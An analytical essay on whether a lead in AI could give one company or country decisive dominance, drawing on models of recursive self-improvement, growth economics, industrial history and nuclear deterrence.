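| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the leader needs for ten doublings | 23 months | 40 months | 81 months |
| Time its next doubling takes | 1 month | 4 months | 16 months |
| Leader's *A* relative to the follower's after ten doublings | 8 | 2 | 1.2 |

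A four-month lead equals a factor of 2 at the end of the first doubling in all three cases. That factor grows to 8 if progress accelerates and shrinks to 1.2 if progress slows. Full automation of AI research is therefore not enough to establish the third premise.

With β at 0.4, each doubling in the model takes about 13% less time than the one before, and *A* becomes infinite after 31 months. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Researchers use such models to describe the period before some limit takes effect. He also notes that *A* measures efficiency, so the model describes an explosion in the supply of AI labour, not in intelligence. A million competent AI researchers might miss an idea that one better researcher would see.

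### The time each round takes

The model treats improvement as continuous, but developers improve AI in rounds. They must design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time" and thinks modellers have neglected it.

Growth to infinity by a fixed date requires infinitely many rounds of improvement before that date. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers running on the computers they were improving. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third six months, and the total never exceeds four years. If each round takes at least a week, at most about 200 rounds fit into four years, and a finite improvement in each cannot add up to infinity. Ord proves that, in his model, growth to infinity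 by a fixed date requires the rounds to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to stay finite, and the improvements to add up without limit.

He thinks it very unlikely that developers could shorten the rounds indefinitely. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful improvements without changes to the underlying model. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades to develop.

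Ord therefore thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle at a faster exponential rate when the rounds could get no shorter, and eventually level off. During the faster exponential phase, the formula for a lead applies again, with a shorter doubling time. When the leader levels off, a follower with the same methods and resources reaches the same level a few months later. The leader would then lose its advantage unless it had used those months to stop its rivals or had found a way to reach a higher level than they could.

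The rounds also make the size of a lead vary over time. If each round takes six months and the follower is four months behind, the follower is a generation behind for four months out of every six and level with the leader for the other two.

Self-improving AI could still be fast and dangerous. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of ordinary progress every year. A rival four months behind would then trail by more than three years of ordinary progress.

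### Harder ideas and scarce computers

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that it rests on "undersupported growth assumptions" and that neither Bostrom nor the philosopher David Chalmers provides the missing support. One of his objections is that good ideas become harder to find, as they have in drug development and agriculture. A *Summary* of the paper explains that even mildly diminishing returns matter when they compound over many rounds. For example, if the first round adds one unit of improvement and each later round adds 10% less than the one before, the total will never exceed ten units.

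Thorstad is right that the burden of proof lies with those who predict such rapid growth. But a leader might not need to be orders of magnitude ahead. His objections count heavily against an explosion that continues through dozens of doublings, but less against a burst of progress that ends after five or six. Such a burst could still matter if rivals were several doublings behind.

A shortage of computing power could cut such a burst short, because AI researchers need it for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If a developer already has more ideas than it can test, a million additional AI researchers will mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested, though they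 might also choose better experiments. One attempt to measure how far extra labour can replace experimental computing was inconclusive.

Better methods may also need larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that improvements in AI algorithms have so far helped large training runs more than small ones. AI researchers might therefore discover good methods that their employer's computers are too small to use well.

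Amdahl's law also applies here, since some gains run out when AI improves only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause temporary "growth spurts". A leader could move far ahead of a rival during a spurt, but the rival might then catch up while the leader is stuck.

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, have tried to estimate how large a burst of progress software improvements alone could produce. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guessed there was about a 60% chance of it compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of it compressing more than ten. If three years of progress took one year, a four-month lead would amount to a year of progress at the earlier rate. The forecast depends on how far software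 can improve before reaching its limits. In a reply to a critic, one of the authors called the estimates of those limits "especially speculative" and accepted that the range should have been much wider.

The source of the improvement also affects who gains. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one country or company, whereas a "full-stack" explosion, which also requires AI to improve and expand chip production, would involve many countries and industries. A company can rewrite its training software itself, but it needs suppliers around the world to expand chip production.

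### How close AI research is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calculate whether AI progress could already accelerate without more people or computers. In the Jones model, steady growth means that λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of *A*, so dividing *A*'s growth rate by that of research effort gives an estimate of λ/β. They take both to be tripling each year, which makes the ratio 1, the border between acceleration and slowdown.

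That result is very uncertain. The ratio would rise to about 2.1 under one estimate they collect, in which algorithms improve tenfold a year, and fall to about 0.8 under another, in which training methods improve 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale. Their measure of research effort also includes computers for experiments, so automating only the researchers would accelerate progress less than the ratio implies.

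They then account for AI still doing only part of the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. In their data, making training about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points. For progress to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must make research about 2.7 times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

Anthropic's engineers have reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this gain with a 16-point rise in the scores of Anthropic's models since February 2025, when the evidence that AI helped engineers was inconclusive. That works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

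They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from employees' own impressions. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People can also be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all. In METR's 2025 experiment, AI slowed experienced programmers down, although they believed it had made them faster.

Developers' other measures also show a sharp rise, but none tracks how fast AI itself is improving. Anthropic has reported that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but engineers can produce more code without making better discoveries. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months, which shows how much the company values the help rather than how much help it gets. In a more direct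 test, Anthropic compared its model Claude Mythos Preview with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. The model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025.

The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising. It could therefore pass 15% soon, although their calculation is too rough to give a date. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because progress could speed up or slow down later.

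The calculation also describes the speed of progress, not the gap between developers. If every leading developer passed the threshold in the same month, they could all accelerate together. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could then produce large differences in capability, as the formula for a lead would predict.

### Kokotajlo's argument for a gradual transition

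Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one developer might become dominant without an intelligence explosion. He used "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster.

Kokotajlo thought that since the Industrial Revolution, a thirty-year technological lead had been enough for dominance. If technology advanced ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years would be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common today. A developer that already had one and kept its discoveries secret would make further discoveries faster than its rivals, so he expected it to have a reasonable chance of staying ahead for the few years that mattered.

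He later found what he called "my big mistake" in the last step. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage") explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compares the developers to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. At 10 metres a second the cars are 30 metres apart, and at 30 metres a second they are 90 metres apart, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

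Public research can shorten the leader's lead. Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the rival is three years behind. If published discoveries then allow the rival to gain 1,000 ideas a year, it needs less than four months to gain 300. The leader would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

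He didn't abandon the conclusion entirely. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive strategic advantage, though he gave no calculation for the figure. When a reader suggested that dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than time, he answered "Maybe". If the reader is right, the growing distance between the cars could matter even though they stay three seconds apart.

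With this correction, the argument depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own discoveries. Published work would do little to help rivals catch up with a developer whose AI did most of the world's AI research, but rivals would get most of the same speedup if the leader relied mainly on public ideas.

### How rivals catch up

RAND, an American research organisation, describes two views of an early lead in AGI. In the first, rivals invest and imitate until the advantage disappears, and the main uncertainty is how fast AI spreads to them. In the second, AGI might let the leader make its advantage permanent. The record so far favours the first view, but nobody has yet had an AI capable enough to test the second.

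Publication has probably done the most to spread AI. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Researchers also take unpublished knowledge with them when they change employers. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and within a few years their company was one of OpenAI's main competitors. The leader can also gain staff and funding, since talented people and investors often want to join whoever is ahead.

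Some developers release their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable computers can run the models. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and reported that it matched o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also published R1's weights and much of its method, so other developers did not have to work out the whole method themselves.

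A developer can collect the answers of a rival's model and train its own system to imitate them, even if the rival's weights are secret. This technique is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it is not a neutral source. A leader could prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose sales that help pay for computers.

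Espionage could cut a lead more suddenly than anything else. Aschenbrenner warned in Situational Awareness that China had a clear path to being competitive unless American AI companies drastically improved their security. A rival that copied the leader's newest weights once a month, and had enough computers to run them, would never be more than a month behind. If capability doubled every two weeks, the leader's advantage would never exceed a factor of about 4.5. A rival that also stole the training methods might be able to make the next improvement itself.

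Some of these routes may become less useful as AI progress speeds up. Suppose an engineer has to wait three months before joining a competitor. If capability doubles every four months, the former employer's AI will be less than twice as capable as it was when the engineer left. If it doubles every two weeks, that AI will be about 90 times as capable, and the engineer's knowledge will be much more out of date. Copying files over a network would take no longer than before, so a leader trying to keep its advantage would have to worry more about theft than about resignations.

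### How far behind rivals are

Researchers often estimate the gap between developers by comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best models of any kind. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind on average. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates are about a year old, and the gap may have changed since.

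They are also only a rough guide to the lead that matters for the strategic argument. The leading company's closest competitor may keep its weights secret too, and could then be much less than three months behind. Tests of released models also leave out any better models the leader is using internally. Developers may also train their models for popular tests, which would make a follower look closer than it is.

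At today's speed, the difference between the estimates of the lead matters little. If capability doubles every four months, a three-month lead makes the leader 1.7 times as capable as its rival, and an eight-month lead makes it 4 times as capable. If capability doubled every two weeks, those ratios would be about 90 and 170,000.

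## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

Economic growth would be the most peaceful way for a country to turn a lead in AI into dominance. A country that produced nine-tenths of the world's goods and services could outspend all the others combined without invading anyone. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines this route. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

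### The growth-gap calculation

Suppose one country's output grows at a rate g₁ and everyone else's combined output grows at g₂. After t years, the ratio of its output to theirs is

R(t) = R(0) · e^((g₁ − g₂)t)

Davidson puts the United States at about 25% of world output, so the ratio of its output to everyone else's is 1 to 3. At 90%, the ratio would be 9 to 1, which is 27 times as high. The natural logarithm of 27 is about 3.3, so the time needed to reach 90% is about 3.3 divided by the gap between the US growth rate and the rest of the world's.

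| Growth gap | Years from 25% to 50% | Years from 25% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 110 | 330 |
| 5 points | 22 | 66 |
| 30 points | 3.7 | 11 |
| 100 points | 1.1 | 3.3 |

The starting share matters much less than the gap in growth rates. Adjusting for price differences between countries lowers the American share to about 15%, but this adds only about a fifth to the times in the last column.

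China outgrew the world by more than five percentage points a year for three decades after 1980, when its economy grew by roughly 10% a year and the world's by about 3%. But China was poor and could copy what richer countries had already invented. No country at the technological frontier has kept up such a gap for close to 66 years.

The formula also assumes that rivals never start growing as fast as the leader. If they get the same technology later and grow at the same rate, the ratio stops rising. Multiplying it by 27 takes about 4.75 doublings of the leader's economy while other economies don't grow at all. With output doubling every year, the leader needs a head start of nearly five years. A head start of four months, typical of today's gaps between AI developers, would raise its share from 25% to only about 30%.

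### Robots that build robots

No economy has ever doubled every year, partly because nobody can manufacture workers. A country that built twice as many factories would have no one to staff the new ones. If AI could do all the thinking and control robots well enough to do the physical work, factories could produce their own workforce. The resulting rapid growth in physical production is called an industrial explosion.

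*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast it could be. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list each industry's machines and buildings. From these he calculates how quickly the whole system could reproduce itself if it reinvested everything, a method that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In the simplest case, if machines worth $100 can replace those that wear out and also make $60 worth of new machines in a year, the economy can grow by 60% a year.

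Replacing the workers is a small part of the cost. Binder assumes a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour. It would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock.

His longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds one obstacle at a time. The table gives its results for factories that run day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation.

| What the calculation includes | Annual growth rate | Doubling time |
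|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

These rates are continuous, like those in the growth-gap formula. At the last rate, the 4.75 doublings would take about ten years. Binder considers his estimates conservative because he assumes no new technology beyond what full automation requires.

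But they describe an economy already rebuilt for growth. Construction would be about 20% of its output, up from 5% today, and machinery 17%, up from 1%. During the rebuilding, Binder estimates, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. A leader could therefore use up much of its head start before reaching the growth rates in the table.

Chip production might also limit a country's growth. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* had thought expanding the production of advanced semiconductors would be the main difficulty, though he didn't expect it to prevent fairly fast growth.

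The larger uncertainty is whether full automation will happen at all. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. That seems right. Binder's own series grants that economists who predict slow growth may be correct if they are really predicting that some work will stay with humans.

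The country with the best AI might not be the one that industrialises fastest. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still become the dominant industrial power. China makes nearly 30% of the world's manufactured goods and the United States about 17%, so China would start with more of the factories that build robots. Davidson and MacAskill describe three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines build more machines without human workers, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. The last stage is what Drexler called molecular manufacturing, and forecasts that rely on it assume that all its unsolved problems will be solved.

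### Growth that speeds up with size

Binder's doubling times are constant. Davidson expects them to shrink, because an economy that can make its own workers turns extra output into extra labour, and extra labour into still more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed growth up much. In his model, output follows

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. On this path an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose two blocs that don't trade with each other start with 60% and 40% of world output and grow at 6% and 4% a year. After ten years the larger bloc has 69% of the total, after fifteen it has 86%, and after sixteen it has 93%. In the seventeenth year its output becomes infinite, so this model too holds only until growth meets some limit.

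This arithmetic is bad for the United States if every country has the same technology. The countries that produce the other 75% of world output could trade with one another and, as one large economy, outgrow the United States. Davidson therefore thinks a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

He considers it plausible that a lead in AI would get the United States that far. He notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (This works only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73% of world output. Multiplying the US share of 25% by eight would give 200%.) A group of countries could get there more easily, since the United States and its allies already produce more than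 half of world output.

A leader that stopped trading would lose access to goods it can't make. No country produces advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to reinvent the chip-making machines it now buys from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output, and if its own output then doubled every year, it would recover in about nineteen months. Threatening to stop trading might be enough, because its partners would have good reason to offer better terms. But he assumes the break hurts every country equally. A country that had to replace ten missing industries would suffer more than a bloc that had to replace two.

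Davidson is most troubled by the possibility that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew quickly by adopting technology developed elsewhere, and he expects AI to spread the same way, partly because its owners will want to sell it. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a great deal by showing workers in a German factory how to build better robots, but those robots would be in Germany, where they could build more. If several AI companies competed for the contract, the Germans might also keep most of the profit.

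To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales, stop spies and hackers, and keep rivals from buying a robot and taking it apart. Davidson thinks this would require an enormous, well-coordinated effort, and he doubts that the United States would make that effort against other democracies. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their controls on chip exports and work together to outgrow authoritarian states.

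A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that secrets would be much easier to keep once AI had replaced the human researchers who now leak them. He thought that even a small nation with a sizeable head start could then outgrow everyone else, if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. His argument applies to spying on AI research, but it has little bearing on the robot in the German factory unless the leading country sells nothing abroad.

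Members of a winning bloc would also have reason to worry about each other. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could band together and outgrow the other forty-nine, and then twenty-six of the winners could do the same to the remaining twenty-five. People who foresaw this might never form the first group. A single country faces less of this risk, because its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

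A country that outgrew the rest of the world might not stay ahead, because rivals could catch up once it reached the limits of technology. Davidson thinks it could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would be hard to overtake. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space, but a country with 90% of the world's output might ignore it.

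Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. A company with $1 trillion of machinery and a nine-month lead in AI would have to double its machinery every month to pass the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital that everyone else owns before its rivals caught up. At one doubling a year, it would need almost nine years. Davidson bet against monthly doubling soon after AGI, though he later decided it was more plausible if an intelligence explosion came first.

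### Tasks that machines cannot do

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises an essay by the growth economist Charles Jones, notes that electricity, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. Computing power per machine has risen about 100-million-fold since the early 1970s, but office workers' productivity has not risen in proportion.

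Jones explains this with "weak links". If production needs many different tasks, the scarcest one limits the whole. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, for how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, even an infinite amount of one task can't replace the others. If AI performed a set of tasks infinitely well, and those tasks now account for a share s of the economy, total output would be multiplied by

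(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely good software would raise output by less than 1%. They take cognitive work to be about a third of the economy, and doing all of it infinitely well would raise output by about 19%. (Their preliminary draft gives 18%.) Even if AI did 95% of the economy's work infinitely well, output would rise only 3.6-fold.

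These calculations hold the amount of all other work fixed, so people who lose their jobs to AI do nothing else. Binder argues instead that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. This is a good reply if the last task is one many people could learn, such as wiring buildings, but a weaker one if it needs rare skills or years of training.

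In Jones and Tonetti's full model, workers can change tasks, and machines take over part of the research that produces new ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches nearly 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

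Applied to these results, the growth-gap formula implies that a country growing at 2.5% while everyone else grew at 2% would need about 660 years to go from 25% of world output to 90%. At 9.6% against 2%, it would need about 43 years, or less if its growth kept accelerating.

The model relies on some shaky measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in the past, a step they call "heroic". In their central estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers across private business. If past automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The fast scenario also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate.

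Critics object more to the assumed pace of automation than to the idea of weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a version of the model in which the fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows for. At the other extreme, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. Binder complains that such forecasts assume AI will keep only its 2023 abilities. Acemoglu wasn't trying to forecast AGI, so his figure is a poor guide to its effects.

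Binder and Jones also measure different things. Jones measures GDP, the market value of everything an economy produces, and Binder counts physical goods. When machines make a product very cheaply, its share of spending tends to shrink, and slow-growing services such as child care make up more of GDP. A country's output of steel and drones could therefore double every year while its GDP grew much more slowly. Physical output is the better measure for the strategic argument, because an arms race depends on goods such as drones and not on services such as child care. But weak links can also stop drone production if a drone needs a chip or a mineral that the country can't get.

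Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits and bring its dangers sooner. An economy has to strengthen nearly every link to grow much faster, whereas an attacker needs to break only one.

### Britain's lead and how it ended

The Industrial Revolution is the usual precedent for one country pulling away from the others. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing, in per cent:

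| | 1750 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 4.3 | 9.5 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 | 32.0 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 29.8 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 3.6 |

Between 1750 and 1880, the ratio of Britain's manufacturing to the rest of the world's rose about fifteenfold. Figures this old are rough, but the upward trend is clear. A growth gap of only 2.1 percentage points a year, sustained for 130 years, was enough to produce that increase.

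Industry also helped Britain gain an empire that, at its largest, held about a quarter of the world's land and people. In the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, British forces with steam-powered gunboats defeated China, which had manufactured about three times as much as Britain a decade earlier. A country can evidently win a war with better weapons long before it produces more than its rival. But industry doesn't explain the whole empire. The East India Company won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, before James Watt had improved the steam engine, and it controlled most of India by 1818.

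Britain did not dominate the other industrial powers either. It tried to stop its technology from spreading by banning skilled craftsmen from emigrating until the 1820s and restricting machinery exports until 1843. But Samuel Slater memorized how cotton-spinning machines worked, left for America in 1789, and soon built them in Rhode Island. British investors later helped pay for American railways.

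The United States and Germany then went beyond copying Britain. By the late nineteenth century both had larger populations than Britain, both protected their industries with tariffs, and German firms led the world in synthetic dyes. By 1913 Germany made more than twice as much steel as Britain, and the United States about four times as much. After 1880 the growth gap was nearly two percentage points a year against Britain, almost as large as the gap had once been in its favour.

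Supporters of the strategic argument can take encouragement from Britain's low starting point. Its manufacturing output grew about fifteenfold relative to the rest of the world's, which raised its share of the world total from 2% to 23%. The same relative growth would raise America's share of world output from a quarter today to about 84%. But a small share is much easier to multiply than a large one. Britain also began its rise when few governments understood what was happening, whereas the rivals of a country that tried to repeat it with AI would know about Britain's example.

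### Ding on why nations rise

Jeffrey Ding draws a different lesson from Britain. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain power by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, contrary to the common view that they rise by inventing new industries first and keeping the profits. Spreading a technology this widely takes decades. In his account, it depends on "skill infrastructure", meaning the schools, training and technical standards that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers able to apply it.

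Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. To explain Britain's early lead, Ding emphasises the spread of machinery through many industries and the mechanics who could build and adapt it, whereas historians often credit cotton. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools but fewer such mechanics.

In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, the most scientific of the new industries, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to American manufacturers' wide use of machine tools and interchangeable parts, and to colleges that trained many mechanical engineers.

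Ding's third case is Japan, which led in consumer electronics and memory chips by the 1980s. Many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because it used computers in more of its economy and trained more people in software.

Three cases can't rule out other explanations, such as America's huge domestic market and abundant coal, iron and oil, or Japan's financial crash in the 1990s. Still, they count against the assumption that whoever invents a technology will gain the most power from it.

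Ding's theory favours the United States over China in AI. He thinks that people who judge China by its patents and scientific papers overestimate it, because it has been better at producing new technology than at spreading it. The United States has had a broader base of universities and engineers able to apply AI. He therefore advises American leaders to widen that base and worry less about guarding every breakthrough. Since his book came out two years ago, China has turned to the problem he identified. In August 2025 its government published an "AI Plus" plan to get AI into most parts of the economy.

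### If AI supplies the skills

Ding's theory assumes that applying a new technology requires skilled people, who take a long time to train. AI may be able to do part of their work. Binder expects AGI to spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like the car. A firm that installed electric motors had to find an engineer who understood them, but AGI would provide that expertise itself.

The evidence so far favours Ding. In the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI increased the amount of coding far more than the number of software releases, and in the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models it didn't measurably help beginners complete the core tasks. These results show that skills still matter today, but none of these systems was AGI, so skills may not always matter.

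Some skills could stay scarce even if AI did nearly all the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that checking AI's work is the last weak link, and that even if AI did 99% of tasks, human oversight of the rest would limit growth. Ding's theory would then hold in a modified form, with the advantage going to countries that trained the most people to check AI's work, or that were willing to skip the checks.

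If AI could also do the checking, training people would matter far less. Countries would still differ in how much electricity, computing power and machinery they had, and in how quickly their governments let firms use them. A country with poor schools but plenty of power stations and factories could catch up faster than Germany or the United States did in the nineteenth century, because it wouldn't have to educate a generation of engineers first.

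Other countries would need access to the AI to gain the skills it provides. If the leader sold its systems abroad, or rivals built their own, those skills would spread too, and outgrowing the world would be harder than Ding's history suggests. If the leader could keep its systems to itself, its rivals would lack both the technology and the engineers to catch up. But the leader would also need enough power, minerals and factories at home to use all that skill.

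## Whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

A country whose economy had outgrown all others could build more drones, ships and aircraft than all its rivals combined, but a rival able to destroy its cities could still deter it. Its military dominance would therefore depend on whether its rivals had second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. As long as they did, the country could win every battle and still suffer losses that outweighed the benefits of victory.

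The political scientist James Fearon defends this view in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a determined great power could have conquered such a country unless it had a strong ally. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but cannot safely invade it, and has not even been able to make the Kim family stop building nuclear weapons.

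Fearon's explanation, taken from the strategist Thomas Schelling, is that nuclear weapons can strike an enemy's population without first defeating its army. He compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear states to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Extra warheads may not help much. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) disputes the claim that nuclear superiority gave states leverage in the Cuban Missile Crisis and three later confrontations.

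AI could overcome nuclear deterrence only if its owner could use it to disarm a nuclear rival before the rival could retaliate, or to stop almost everything the rival launched.

### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence would make it possible to overcome nuclear deterrence. In Situational Awareness, he compares its military effect to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as its opponents, and plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

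He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, stealth and night sights. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent. He emphasises that "no godlike advances are necessary" for this.

The war is good evidence that better technology can make numbers almost irrelevant. But Gubrud's objection that the two sides were not equals applies here too. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so its leaders could not make the coalition regret winning. The coalition did badly in the part of the war most relevant to nuclear deterrence. Iraq fired nearly 90 Scud missiles, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia, from launchers it moved by road. Coalition aircraft hunted those launchers for weeks, but the US Air Force's own survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. If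 the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the coalition might never have attacked.

Aschenbrenner also thinks an AI lead of a couple of years, or possibly just months, would let its holder destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. He suggests several ways to do this, including better sensors, swarms of tiny drones, mass-produced interceptors, hacking and inventions nobody has yet imagined. He doesn't estimate how likely any of them is to work.

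### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile silos don't move, and rivals know where they are. A nuclear state that fears a surprise attack therefore relies on weapons that the attacker can't find, mainly submarines at sea and missiles on trucks.

Nuclear weapons may be getting easier to find and destroy. Lieber and Press (2017) argue that engineers have made weapons more accurate and sensors more powerful while arms-control treaties have reduced the number of targets. Together these changes make a disarming strike easier, even though each might look stabilising alone. Non-nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyberattacks add to the danger. Greater accuracy also allows smaller warheads. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) draws on Lieber and Press's work to suggest that a strike on nuclear forces might kill tens of thousands of people rather than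 millions, and a government might find such a strike easier to order.

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the strongest recent version of Aschenbrenner's case. He thinks a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. Much of the price of a satellite or an undersea drone comes from design, testing and paperwork, which AI could do. A country with a large lead in AI could therefore afford to watch the oceans and roads far more closely than anyone does now.

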